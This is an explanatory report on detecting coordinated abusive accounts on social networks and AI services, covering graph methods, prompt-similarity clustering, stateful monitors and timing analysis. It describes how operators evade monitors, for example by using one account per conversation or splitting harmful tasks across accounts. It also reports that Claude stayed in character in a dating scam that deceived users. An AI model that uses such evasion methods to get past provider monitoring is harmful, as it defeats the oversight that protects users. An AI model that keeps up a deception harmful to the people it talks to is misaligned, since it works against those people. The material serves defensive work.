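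An analyst can break the chains by ignoring details that very many accounts share, or by requiring two accounts to share several details before linking them. A third option is a *community detection* algorithm, which groups accounts together only if they have more links among themselves than expected from each account's total number of links. This usually separates two dense groups that are connected only by a thin chain.

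### Trust that spreads from known good accounts

Social networks faced fake accounts long before AI providers did, and they could use friendships between accounts to help detect them. In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues describe SybilRank, a method they tried out at Tuenti, a Spanish social network. Its name comes from *Sybils*, the term researchers use for the fake identities that one person creates. The method assumes that fake accounts can befriend one another freely but make few friends among real people.

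SybilRank starts from accounts that staff have checked and believe to be real. It gives them a fixed amount of "trust", which then moves along friendships in rounds. In each round, every account divides all its trust equally among its friends and receives whatever they send:

new trust of v = Σ (old trust of u / number of u's friends), summed over all of v's friends u.

The paper works through an example with five real accounts and four fakes, where a single friendship connects the two groups. Two of the real accounts start with 324 units of trust each. One has two friends and sends 162 units to each, and the other has three and sends 108 to each. After four rounds, the real accounts hold 550 of the 648 units and the fakes hold 98, because trust can reach the fakes only through the one friendship.

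SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that a fake gains nothing by befriending hundreds of other fakes. It treats the accounts with the lowest scores as suspects. The real accounts end up with 30 to 48 units per friend and the fakes with 5 to 18.

The method works only if it stops early. In the same example, after more than fifty rounds, every account has 27 units of trust per friend, so the ranking is useless. SybilRank therefore runs for a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of accounts.

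Suppose the fakes have g friendships with real users, these friendships fall at random, and the real users are well connected among themselves. The method then guarantees that the number of fakes ranked above real users is at most of the order of g × log n, where n is the number of accounts. An operator who opens another thousand accounts therefore gains very little unless more real users accept friend requests from the fakes.

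Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti's complete friendship graph from August 2011, with 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. They inspected 2,000 accounts at the bottom of the ranking, and all were fake. They then sampled 100 accounts from each successive block of 50,000. All 100 from the lowest block were fake, as were about 90% of those sampled from the lowest 200,000 accounts. Above that, the share dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%. Only about 5% of the user-reported accounts that Tuenti's staff had been inspecting were fake.

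This was a great improvement for staff deciding which accounts to look at first. It is harder to tell how many fakes the method missed, because Tuenti kept its total number of fakes confidential. The researchers also excluded very new accounts beforehand, because honest newcomers have few friends and would have ranked low.

The drop after the first 200,000 came from fakes that had made many real friends. *Íntegro* (2017) starts from this weakness and argues that attackers can befriend large numbers of real users with simple tricks. It adds a prediction of which real users are likely to fall for them. Boshmaf (2016) reports that at Tuenti this made precision up to ten times as high as SybilRank's.

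### Unusually dense blocks

A different approach looks for what fake accounts are used to do. An operator who sells fake followers or reviews has to link many accounts to the same customers, which creates a block of links much denser than its surroundings. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to find such blocks even when the accounts also behave like ordinary users some of the time.

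FRAUDAR uses a graph that links accounts to objects, such as restaurants they review or people they follow. The density of a block of accounts and objects is the total weight of the links inside it divided by the number of accounts and objects it contains. If d accounts link to an object, each of those links has weight 1 / log(d + 5), so links to popular objects count for less. This resembles the likelihood ratio, in which a common detail is weaker evidence than a rare one.

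The discount can change which group looks more suspicious when the same formula is applied to accounts and network addresses. If one operator's 20 accounts all use the same 10 addresses, they form 200 links among 30 points, a density of 6.7 when every link counts as 1. If a university's 20,000 students each use all 10 of its addresses, they form 200,000 links among 20,010 points, a density of 10. Without the discount, the university therefore looks more suspicious than the operator. With it, each of the operator's links weighs 0.31 and each of the students' links weighs 0.10, so the densities fall to 2.1 for the operator and 1.0 for the university.

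Checking every possible block would take far too long, so FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph, removes the account or object whose links add the least weight, and repeats this until nothing is left. It then returns the densest set it passed through.

The result always has at least half the density of the best possible block. If the best block has density D, each of its members must contribute links with a total weight of at least D, or else removing that member would raise the density. Just before the algorithm first removes a member of the best block, that member still contributes at least D. It is the weakest point left, so every other remaining point contributes at least D too. Each link belongs to two points, so adding up all the contributions counts it at most twice, and the density at that moment is at least D/2.

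Hooi and colleagues use the term *camouflage* for ordinary-looking links, such as those a fake account creates by following famous singers as well as its paying customers. These links don't lower the density of the fraudulent block, because the discount on each link depends on how popular the followed account is, not on how many accounts the follower follows.

From the half-density guarantee they derive a limit on hidden fraud. Suppose m fake accounts serve n customers, and at least a share λ of each customer's links comes from the fakes. If G is the density of the block that FRAUDAR found, the fakes can have at most

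2 × (m + n) × G × log(m/λ + 5)

links to their customers without being detected. On a set of TripAdvisor reviews, with λ at one half, 50 fake accounts serving 100 businesses would have to place fewer than 2% of the 5,000 possible reviews. That is fewer than 100 reviews, or about two per account.

The limit depends on G, and therefore on the densest block in the data, which may consist of honest users. If honest users already form very dense blocks, a less dense fraudulent block can go undetected. The limit was tighter on the TripAdvisor data than on a set of Amazon reviews.

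The largest test used the Twitter graph of July 2009, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. FRAUDAR found a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, in which 68% of possible follows existed. The researchers sampled 125 accounts from each side, shuffled them with two control groups of 100, and labelled the accounts without knowing which group each came from. They counted 57% of the sampled followers and 40% of the sampled followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 12% of random users and 25% of users with similar numbers of followers.

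That is a clear difference, but deleted accounts counted as fraudulent even though people also leave Twitter for other reasons. The better evidence is that 41% of the sampled followers had tweets advertising one of two follower-buying services, while almost nobody in the control groups did. Even so, a provider that suspended every account in the block could not have shown individual wrongdoing for a large share of them.

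### What Facebook runs

Facebook accounts are linked by more than friendships or reviews. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that had been classifying Facebook accounts for more than two years. It computes over 20,000 features for each account, and almost all the information comes from the account's friends, its groups, the devices it uses and other accounts created from the same network address. A shared address can expose an operator who registers accounts in batches.

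A feature might be the average age of the accounts that share a device with a given account. The system follows links about two steps out and samples up to 50 neighbours per feature to limit computation.

By design, the system does not use an account's own behaviour. In one experimental spam detector, whether an account had posted a link became the dominant feature, and the detector flagged almost everyone who posted links. An operator can also change such a feature in a minute, but would find it much harder to change the average behaviour of all of an account's friends.

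Training has two stages because careful human judgements are expensive. A neural network first learns from more than 30 million rough labels, taken from user reports and automatic rules, and condenses the features into a short list of numbers. A second model then learns from 240,000 accounts that human reviewers labelled.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on accounts that had got past Facebook's earlier filters. When they set it so that 95% of the accounts it flagged were abusive, it found half of the abusive accounts. A model that used only each account's own behaviour could not reach 95% precision at any setting. The test set contained equal numbers of abusive and innocent accounts, which makes high precision easier to reach than in real traffic. However, precision in actual use stayed above 97% for a month.

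Over that month, abusive accounts made up 3.8% of active accounts. The researchers estimate that the share would have been 5.2% without the system, a reduction of 27%. They saw no sign of operators adapting to it, although operators had sometimes evaded earlier detectors within hours.

All these figures come from Facebook's own staff and reviewers, but they are still the best evidence here that links can support decisions on a large scale. Facebook can combine thousands of weak links with hundreds of thousands of human judgements.

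### AI accounts have no friends

Most of this depends on links that an AI service doesn't have. A friendship on Tuenti is evidence because a real person can refuse it, whereas accounts can share a network address without anyone agreeing to it. If a provider let trust spread through shared addresses, a scammer on a campus network would gain trust from 20,000 honest students without fooling any of them.

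FRAUDAR's assumption that fraud must leave a link also fails here, but for a different reason. A fake review has to link to the restaurant that paid for it, whereas an account on an AI service only needs to get an answer from the model. If the operator gives every account its own card and address, the graph may contain no link between the accounts. FRAUDAR's limit on how much fraud can stay hidden also requires fakes to make up a noticeable share of each object's links, which is true of an operator's private server but not of a busy public network. An AI provider's data also contains very dense blocks of innocent accounts, such as those from a large company's rollout.

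Facebook's approach applies partly to AI services. Accounts there also have devices, addresses and registration batches, but they don't have friends and groups, whose behaviour is hardest for an operator to control.

EvilCohort is the closest fit, because it needs only a list of which accounts used which IP addresses. Stringhini and colleagues built it to find accounts that criminals operate through networks of infected computers. It takes a day of activity and keeps only accounts that connected from many addresses. It then links pairs of accounts, weighting each link by the number of addresses the pair shares, and runs a community detection algorithm to find groups of closely linked accounts.

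EvilCohort was tested on one day's email from 21.4 million webmail accounts. If a simple rule had flagged every account used from ten or more addresses, 32% of the flagged accounts would have been false positives, since people read their mail at home, at work and on the move. With a threshold of ten addresses, EvilCohort flagged 25,490 accounts, of which 1.7% were false positives. But it detected only about a tenth of the accounts the webmail company already knew to be heavy spammers, because most of these used fewer than ten addresses.

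The 1.7% figure also makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers counted a whole cluster as malicious if at least 10% of its accounts were known spammers. On a looser test over five months, 59% of the 1.2 million flagged accounts had sent at least one message that the company's filter marked as spam on the day of detection. The rest may have been spammers that the filter missed, but the data cannot show whether they were.

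Of the 116 clusters in the one-day test, 48 were false alarms, but these averaged 9 accounts each, while the malicious ones averaged about 370. The researchers suggest that the small clusters came from people who shared a router and whose internet provider kept changing the router's address. Users of Tor, a network that hides where its users connect from, could also form a cluster, because they all appear to come from the same set of exit machines. Ignoring small clusters would have removed most of the false alarms on the webmail service. On an AI service, it would avoid flagging families but would still flag large companies, along with any campaign big enough to resemble one.

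Timing can link accounts when shared details don't. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, by Cao, Yang and colleagues, describes SynchroTrap, a system that clusters accounts that act at roughly the same times.

### One conversation per account, and a dozen customers on one

Two cases from AI providers show that the number of accounts can differ greatly from the number of people using them. The first is ScopeCreep, an operation that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) attributes to a Russian-speaking operator. The operator used ChatGPT to develop Windows malware and hid it in a fake copy of a tool for video gamers. The operator registered each account with a temporary email address, used it for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it and opened another.

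None of these accounts had a history, so an analyst could not compare this week's behaviour with last week's, and a rule about heavy use would never have applied. OpenAI credits its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" without explaining how it connected the accounts. The operator brought the same project to each new account, pasting in code and error messages. This let OpenAI see the tools and the servers behind them. Anyone who replaces the account after every conversation has to explain the unfinished work to the model again, so in a case like this the content may link the accounts better than the metadata does.

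In the second case, by contrast, Anthropic described in September 2026 an account that someone had used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The account had a randomly generated email address and was first used soon after it was created. Its operator logged in through proxies, which are machines that pass on other people's traffic. An "account farm" that Anthropic had already banned used the same proxies.

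The account was a relay, a small proxy service through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The grant application was one customer's work and took about an hour. The shared proxies were good evidence about the reseller but gave no information about the scientist, who may never have heard of the account farm. An investigator might well have pictured one secretive virologist with many accounts. An analyst who read the account history as one person's would have misjudged that person's interests, because it also contained the other customers' messages.

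So a provider can't assume that each account belongs to one person or that each person has one account, and both assumptions are false for large proxy networks.

Separate operators can also share infrastructure. OpenAI banned accounts that used infrastructure related to two hacking groups which public reports attribute to China. The activity came from the same networks but fell into separate subsets, one for researching targets and another for setting up servers and writing software. OpenAI described them as multiple threat actors, but a graph of shared addresses would have shown a single cluster.

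Even when accounts are correctly linked, some may not have been used in the campaign. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of probable freelancers in Russia who were building software for a swarm of armed drones. Eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. An investigator who started with one of those eight would have found no reason in its conversations to look for the ninth.

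## When do similar prompts point to coordination?

An operator who gives every account its own card and network address leaves no shared payment or network details to link them. But the operator still has to prompt for what they want, and the prompts from forty accounts used for one scam will often be similar. An analyst can look for similar text, structure or meaning. Searching by structure or meaning finds prompts that a search for copied text would miss, but it also groups more unrelated users together.

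### The same text

To find exact copies, a provider can run every prompt through a hash function and look for repeated codes. One extra space changes the code, so it helps to convert the text to lowercase and remove punctuation and extra spaces first.

Near-copies need a measure of overlap. Take these two prompts:

- write a friendly reply to this customer complaint
- write a friendly reply to this angry complaint

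Each prompt contains six sequences of three consecutive words. The prompts share four of these, and there are eight different sequences in total, so their overlap, or Jaccard similarity, is 4/8 = 0.5.

Calculating this overlap for every pair among millions of prompts would take far too long. *MinHash* estimates it from a short list of numbers for each prompt. A hash function assigns a number to every sequence in a prompt, and the provider keeps only the smallest. The provider repeats this with other hash functions to complete the list. The table uses invented numbers from four functions.

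| Three-word sequence | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| write a friendly | both | 52 | 23 | 11 | 85 |
| a friendly reply | both | 17 | 71 | 64 | 48 |
| friendly reply to | both | 88 | 6 | 37 | 62 |
| reply to this | both | 34 | 58 | 90 | 19 |
| to this customer | first | 61 | 40 | 26 | 33 |
| this customer complaint | first | 9 | 92 | 55 | 70 |
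| to this angry | second | 73 | 31 | 78 | 4 |
| this angry complaint | second | 45 | 15 | 42 | 57 |
| **Smallest, first prompt** | | 9 | 6 | 11 | 19 |
| **Smallest, second prompt** | | 17 | 6 | 11 | 4 |

The smallest numbers match for two of the four functions, so the estimate is 0.5. This works because the smallest of the eight numbers is equally likely to belong to any of the eight sequences, and the two prompts have the same smallest number exactly when it belongs to one of the four sequences they share. With 64 functions, the estimate is typically off by about 0.06. The provider can then sort prompts into groups by parts of their lists and compare only prompts in the same group.

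The right similarity threshold depends on prompt length. Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word prompt gives a similarity to the original of 0.94, while the same change in a 20-word prompt gives 0.71.

*Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares exact matching with MinHash on 13,197 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Exact matching marked 5.81% of the prompts as duplicates, and MinHash with a threshold of 0.9 marked 31.32%. A near-copy alone is therefore weak evidence of coordination, since nearly a third of the prompts in this collection have one.

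### The same template

A template is a fixed text with slots whose contents change. Suppose 300 accounts send the same 100-word instruction, each followed by a different 1,000-word letter. Any two of these prompts have a similarity below 0.05 because the letters make up most of the text, so running MinHash on the whole text would miss them.

One remedy is to compare only the openings of conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's conversations with AI change over time, treats a WildChat conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations start with the same 500 characters. A template for requesting prompts for the image generator Midjourney accounts for 145,547 conversations, or 4.55% of the collection, and the most common template appears about 200,000 times.

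If the changing part comes first, the analyst can count word sequences from anywhere in the prompt. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trains models to imitate users, counted seven-word sequences in the opening prompts of WildChat conversations. Reading the most frequent ones revealed several templates, including one used in 81,196 conversations.

### The same meaning

An embedding model places texts by meaning, so the embeddings of "How do I get back into my router?" and "I'm locked out of my home network settings" should lie close together even though the two prompts share almost no words. Embeddings can also group requests in different languages for the same reason.

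Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented system of this kind at an AI provider. Tamkin and colleagues describe five steps:

1. **Extract attributes.** Clio records several facts about each conversation. Ordinary software can count the messages, while a language model identifies the language and writes a short summary of the topic.
2. **Embed.** Clio turns the summary, not the conversation itself, into an embedding.
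3. **Cluster.** An algorithm called *k-means* places a chosen number of centres, k, among the embeddings. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats this until the groups settle. In practice, k can run to many thousands.
4. **Describe.** Claude reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description.
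5. **Arrange.** Claude helps sort the clusters into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen broad subjects and work down to narrow ones.

How Clio groups conversations depends on the question used to summarize them. If the question is about the topic, Clio will group a student's essay on phishing with a security trainer's slides. Tamkin and colleagues also mention asking about the user's prompting style, which should be more useful for finding a shared template.

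In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats on known topics in several languages, Clio put 94% in the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is good evidence that it sorts chats by subject correctly, but the test didn't measure whether it could pick out a coordinated campaign among innocent conversations on the same subject.

A run over 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. At that price, a provider with 100 million conversations a day would pay nearly $49,000 a day to process them all. A sample is much cheaper, but if a campaign produces 1,000 of those 100 million conversations, a random sample of 100,000 will contain about one of the campaign's conversations.

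K-means also assigns every conversation to a cluster, even if it does not belong with the others there. Tamkin and colleagues found that types of conversation blend gradually into one another instead of forming separate groups. A cluster therefore means very little until someone has looked at what is in it.

### What Clio found

When Clio is used for safety work, authorised staff can trace a cluster to individual accounts, and the system keeps small clusters that its privacy protections would otherwise remove. Tamkin and colleagues report three cases of abuse that Clio uncovered.

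One case was the network that requested search-engine keywords on a single topic. Anthropic detected it in late September 2024, and the accounts turned out to be automated and used to produce spam through the free version of Claude. Tamkin and colleagues noted that the prompts had similar structures. Another case was the group of accounts that used one complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. In the third case, heavy traffic from several accounts suggested policy violations, and the accounts turned out to be used to resell access to Claude. Similar prompts may have mattered less there, since a reseller's customers can ask about anything.

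Several of these attempts used formats that simple text matching would have missed. But in all three cases, Anthropic removed the accounts only after staff had investigated them further. Tamkin and colleagues don't describe what the staff found in the accounts, or how many other suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless. The cases show that clustering by meaning can help uncover real abuse, but not how often it flags innocent people.

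### Why strangers send the same prompts

The main objection to using similar prompts as evidence of coordination is that unrelated people send them all the time. For example, students ask about the same homework, and strangers try the same viral jailbreak. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found many identical or nearly identical prompts, both within a month and from one month to the next, on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different models.

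Software can also lead many unrelated users to send the same text. App developers usually write a *system prompt*, an instruction that the app puts before every user's conversation. Ten thousand users of a recipe app therefore send the same opening text without seeing it. Open-source agents are harder to recognise, because anyone can download one and run it with their own API key. The provider then receives the same long instructions from accounts that have nothing in common except the program they installed.

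Programmers also copy prompts from one another. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected 85,209 prompts from public code and found 8,169 groups of duplicates, the largest with 580 copies. Some copies may come from different files in one project, so the figures don't show how many programmers used the same text. The WildChat counts have a similar weakness, since one person's script can start thousands of conversations.

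### Separating a campaign from a popular prompt

Suppose 300 accounts use the same long instruction to write product reviews. An investigator might start by searching for the instruction on the web and in public code. If it comes from a popular video tutorial, many strangers could have copied it, so the match is weak evidence of coordination, just as a shared campus address is. If the search finds no public source, a common author becomes more likely, although the prompt could still come from a private course or a company's training slides. Dates also help, because accounts that used the text a month before it appeared online can't have copied it from there.

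A public source doesn't rule out coordination, because scammers also watch tutorials. The investigator can check concentration and account age, as with a rise in security questions. If the 300 accounts send only review requests and 280 are less than a week old, they look more like parts of one operation, since a popular template should also attract some established users with other interests.

The best evidence may be where the outputs go. Finding the reviews under 300 different names on one shop's website would point strongly to a common purpose. If they appear on many unrelated shops' sites, the accounts may belong to separate customers who took the same marketing course. The provider usually can't follow text after a user copies it out of a chat window, so investigators have to search the open web or rely on reports from other companies. When an agent publishes the text itself, its requests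 may contain the destination.

### A dating app that looked like a companion app

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a China-based app studio that it labels GTG-15001. The studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write the messages for many of the profiles on them, while presenting every profile as human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

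That works out at around 36 messages a day for each persona. Users got a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media, so that anyone who checked would find a human.

A search for similar prompts would probably have found this traffic easily, since thousands of conversations followed the same instructions. But the system prompt read like that of an ordinary role-play or companion app, where people know they are talking to a machine and want it to stay in character. According to Anthropic, no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. In a few sampled cases, Claude's reasoning noted the harm, including when users mentioned serious illness, but its replies stayed in character.

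The difference was what the users believed. An investigator needed to know how the studio advertised the apps, which comparing prompts could not show. Anthropic also found that the studio got its access through proxy services and that its developer documents described a feature for getting through app-store review.

### Monitors that judge requests together

Researchers have tried to automate some of this with *stateful* monitors, which use earlier requests to assess each new one. An early version protected image classifiers. A small change to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and attackers without access to the classifier's internals often search for such a change by submitting long series of almost identical pictures.

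*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) measured how close each new picture was to the 50 most similar ones from the same account, with an alarm set to go off for 0.1% of ordinary pictures. One standard attack triggered 288 alarms on average before it succeeded, and another triggered 6,377. If every alarm closed an account, the attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts. However, the "ordinary" pictures came from a standard research collection in random order, so the test included nothing like a class of students sending similar prompts about the same homework.

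A stricter threshold catches more attacks but flags more innocent requests. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these monitors can catch at a given false-positive rate.

The text of prompts can also mislead, because someone can split a harmful task into questions that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this. It measures detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, reached only 0.60 on the separate questions, and 0.76 after training on examples of them.

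The researchers then kept a list of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model read them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger model, Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, so the extra history helped mainly when the model could interpret it. Even at 0.86, if a harmless user were compared with an attacker, the harmless user would look more suspicious about one time in seven. The method also assumes that the provider can trace all the prompts to one user, which an operator with many accounts prevents.

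*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption. Its monitor gives each request a suspicion score, embeds it and adds it to the nearest cluster, whichever account it came from. Once a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads them together and decides whether they form an attack. About 99% of requests skip this last step and are barely delayed.

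Researchers hid hacking tasks, each split between several accounts, in ordinary traffic from coding agents and web chats. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the campaigns and refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75% while refusing a similar share of harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the standard one caught 55%, with 1.47% of harmless conversations refused.

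Comparing accounts helped, but the advantage shrank as the background of harmless conversations grew. In the larger test, a 1.47% refusal rate on 27,200 harmless conversations meant about 400 refusals, more than the 272 harmful conversations in the data. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers hadn't expected. The people testing it had reused variants of the same jailbreak in different sessions and accounts.

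### How much similarity is normal?

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tests how well similarity between prompts can reveal coordination when a provider has no useful metadata. The study adds simulated campaigns of 50 accounts to real WildChat traffic. Its detectors look for groups of accounts whose prompts depart from recent traffic in the same direction.

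An analyst needs a *null model*, a calculation of how much coincidence to expect among unrelated users. Khilar found that estimating this from random groups, made by shuffling accounts between weeks, sets the alarm threshold too low, because shuffling breaks up the school classes and company teams that make ordinary traffic similar. Comparing each week with whole past weeks worked better. Even so, one measure of how strongly innocent accounts moved together roughly doubled between two periods of the data, so a provider has to keep measuring it.

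Three detectors were tested on 17 weeks of traffic that had not been used to design them. They caught simple campaigns, which sent maths questions from a public dataset, in 86% to 100% of weeks, and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks. In earlier tests, methods that scored each account separately and FRAUDAR, which searches for dense blocks of linked accounts, both caught almost none of these campaigns.

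The detectors were just as likely to flag innocent teams. When Khilar simulated ten accounts working through a standard set of maths questions to test a model, the detectors raised alarms in 87% to 100% of weeks. They responded to a group moving to a new subject together, which happens in both campaigns and honest evaluations.

Khilar also gives a simple limit on what any such detector can do. Suppose an innocent group that looks exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of ordinary weeks. A detector that catches the campaign with probability p will also flag that group with probability p, so it raises false alarms in at least π × p of ordinary weeks. If the provider tolerates false alarms in a share α of weeks, then

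p ≤ α / π.

If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the tolerance is 1%, no detector that uses only the prompts can catch the campaign more than 10% of the time. A proxy service that forwards real customers' requests may be in this position, although Khilar did not simulate one.

The campaign's share of accounts also matters. In the successful tests, its 50 accounts made up at least a tenth of the total. When campaigns made up 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that caught them reliably with an acceptable number of false alarms. At a large provider, 50 accounts would be far less than 2.5%. Attackers can also make such monitors less effective by adapting to them.

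Similar prompts were much more useful when the provider already knew some of the campaign's accounts. Without any known accounts, one of Khilar's detectors flagged groups made up almost entirely of campaign accounts, but it found only 12% to 31% of the campaign. A search for accounts with similar prompts recovered 96% to 100% of the whole campaign when it started with 30% of the accounts, identified from another source such as a shared payment card. A real investigator should expect to find fewer, because the test's threshold was chosen using knowledge of which accounts belonged to the campaign, and the campaign's size was known in advance.

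## What does the timing of requests show?

A provider that stores no prompts still records when each request arrived. An analyst can check these times for working hours that suggest a time zone, accounts that are active at the same moments, gaps between requests that are too regular for a person, and accounts that react together to an event such as a ban.

### Working hours

To guess where a user lives, an analyst counts an account's requests by hour over several weeks and looks for the long quiet stretch each night. If nearly all requests fall between 01:00 and 10:00 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), they fit a 9-to-6 working day in mainland China, which is eight hours ahead of UTC.

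OpenAI reported this pattern in three cases in 2025, two of them in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*. In "Peer Review", ChatGPT accounts wrote sales pitches for a tool that supposedly monitored social media for protests in the West and sent reports to Chinese security services. In "Sponsored Discontent", accounts wrote Spanish articles criticizing the United States, and news sites in Latin America published them. The third case, "VAGue Focus", was a small network whose users posed as journalists and consultants, apparently to collect intelligence.

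Each case also had evidence besides the hours. All three groups wrote their prompts in Chinese. Some of the Spanish articles named a Chinese company in the byline, and they often appeared on the day the accounts had generated them. In VAGue Focus, the English website of a supposedly Turkish consultancy had a menu item in Chinese.

A pattern of requests during working hours proves nothing about misuse on its own, because most people who use a model for work keep those hours. The pattern doesn't identify a country either, because Singapore, Manila and Perth share Beijing's time, and a call centre in Manila that serves American customers works American hours.

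As with a shared network address, the weight of this evidence depends on the comparison group. Suppose 90% of the accounts in campaigns run from China keep Chinese business hours, compared with 15% of all accounts. The likelihood ratio is then 6. But if 60% of all accounts that write in Chinese keep those hours, the ratio among them is only 1.5, so an analyst who has already considered language learns very little from the timing.

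A mismatch between the hours of requests and the user's claimed location can be more informative. OpenAI banned accounts that people had apparently used to get remote jobs under false identities, in a scheme that may be connected to North Korea. These users asked ChatGPT for cover stories to explain, among other things, their irregular working hours. Night shifts and travel can cause the same mismatch, so it is only a reason to look further.

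Operators may also learn that their hours can reveal them. "Uncle Spam", an operation of Chinese origin that wrote posts on both sides of American political disputes, asked ChatGPT for the best times to post. OpenAI read this as a possible sign of adaptation, because Meta had reported in 2022 that the same group posted during the Chinese working day, which is night in America. However, a company's social media manager might ask the same question. Rescheduling the posts would also change only the times that the social network sees. OpenAI would still see when the text was written, since an operator can write a post in the morning in Beijing and schedule it for the next morning in New York.

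### SynchroTrap

Many unrelated people keep the same working hours, but few are active in the same minutes week after week. SynchroTrap, which Cao and colleagues built to find groups of malicious accounts on Facebook and Instagram, relies on this difference. They reasoned that attackers have a limited number of machines and often have customers with deadlines, so the accounts they control tend to act at around the same time, from the same network addresses or on the same targets.

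The system works in five steps:

1. **Separate the actions.** It analyses each kind of action, such as logins or photo uploads, on its own, because a group may coordinate only one kind.
2. **Match.** Two accounts' actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. The object can be the network address they come from or the page they "like".
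3. **Score.** The system calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two accounts' actions, usually over a week. If one account logs in from an address ten times, another logs in eight times and six of these logins match, the similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5.
4. **Cluster.** The system links every pair above a similarity threshold and follows the links from account to account.
5. **Discard small clusters.** Facebook's security team set the minimum at 200 accounts, because almost all accounts in clusters above that size turned out to be malicious.

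In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns with more than two million accounts. Facebook's security specialists inspected random samples of these accounts by hand.

| Action | Campaigns | Accounts | Malicious in the sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Facebook logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |
| Facebook app installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
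| Facebook photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |

Facebook's existing detectors for page likes, Instagram follows and logins had missed at least three quarters of the accounts that SynchroTrap found. This is strong evidence that timing can expose large campaigns. The study includes no estimate of how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed.

An account could be "malicious" here even if its owner had done nothing wrong. Of the accounts reviewed for app installations, 29% were fake, while 64% belonged to real people and had been taken over by attackers through malware or deception. Facebook gave large groups of detected accounts a test to check that a human was using them, and cancelled only the actions that matched the rest of the cluster.

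Cao and colleagues argue that the system limits the damage even from an attacker with unlimited accounts, because accounts that share an address have to avoid acting at the same times. But their formula for the maximum number of accounts per address gives about 2 × 10⁴⁹ for a week of one-hour windows. The real limit may be far lower, but a limit this high offers no practical protection. *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017), a study of businesses that sell fake likes, found that analysing timing and social links caught only the naive sellers and missed stealthier ones, which avoided acting in lockstep.

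SynchroTrap grew out of an earlier Facebook system, which Beutel, Xu and colleagues describe in *CopyCatch* (2013). CopyCatch looks for groups of users who liked the same pages at around the same times, using only the list of likes and their times. Because it assumes that a user can like a page only once, it is a poor fit for an AI service, where accounts send many requests throughout the day.

An AI provider could apply SynchroTrap's login analysis directly, since it also has IP addresses and login times. To analyze requests, it could look for accounts that share a prompt template instead of a page. But the minimum of 200 accounts would exclude a scam run from forty accounts, and an honest office could meet every criterion for being flagged. If 300 employees each log in once at nine o'clock every weekday from the same address, each pair has five matches out of five distinct actions in a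 week, which gives a similarity of 1.

### How much overlap is coincidence?

To judge whether two accounts overlap too much, an analyst needs a null model for timing. Suppose two strangers are each active in 100 of the 10,080 minutes in a week. If their activity is spread evenly, they should share

100 × 100 / 10,080 ≈ 1 minute.

The number of shared minutes roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare coincidences. If the average is m, the chance of exactly k shared minutes is e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!. The chances for ten or more add up to about 1 in 10 million, so ten shared minutes would look like excellent evidence of a link.

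But people don't spread their activity evenly over the week. If both strangers use the model only in the same 40 working hours, their activity falls within 2,400 minutes instead of 10,080, and the chance rises to about 1 in 100. If they also attend the same five-hour computer class each week and do half their work in it, ten shared minutes would be ordinary.

| What the null model includes | Expected shared minutes | Chance of ten or more |
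| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of activity only | 1.0 | 1 in 10 million |
| The same 40 working hours | 4.2 | 1 in 100 |
| The same hours and a shared five-hour class | 9.5 | 1 in 2 |

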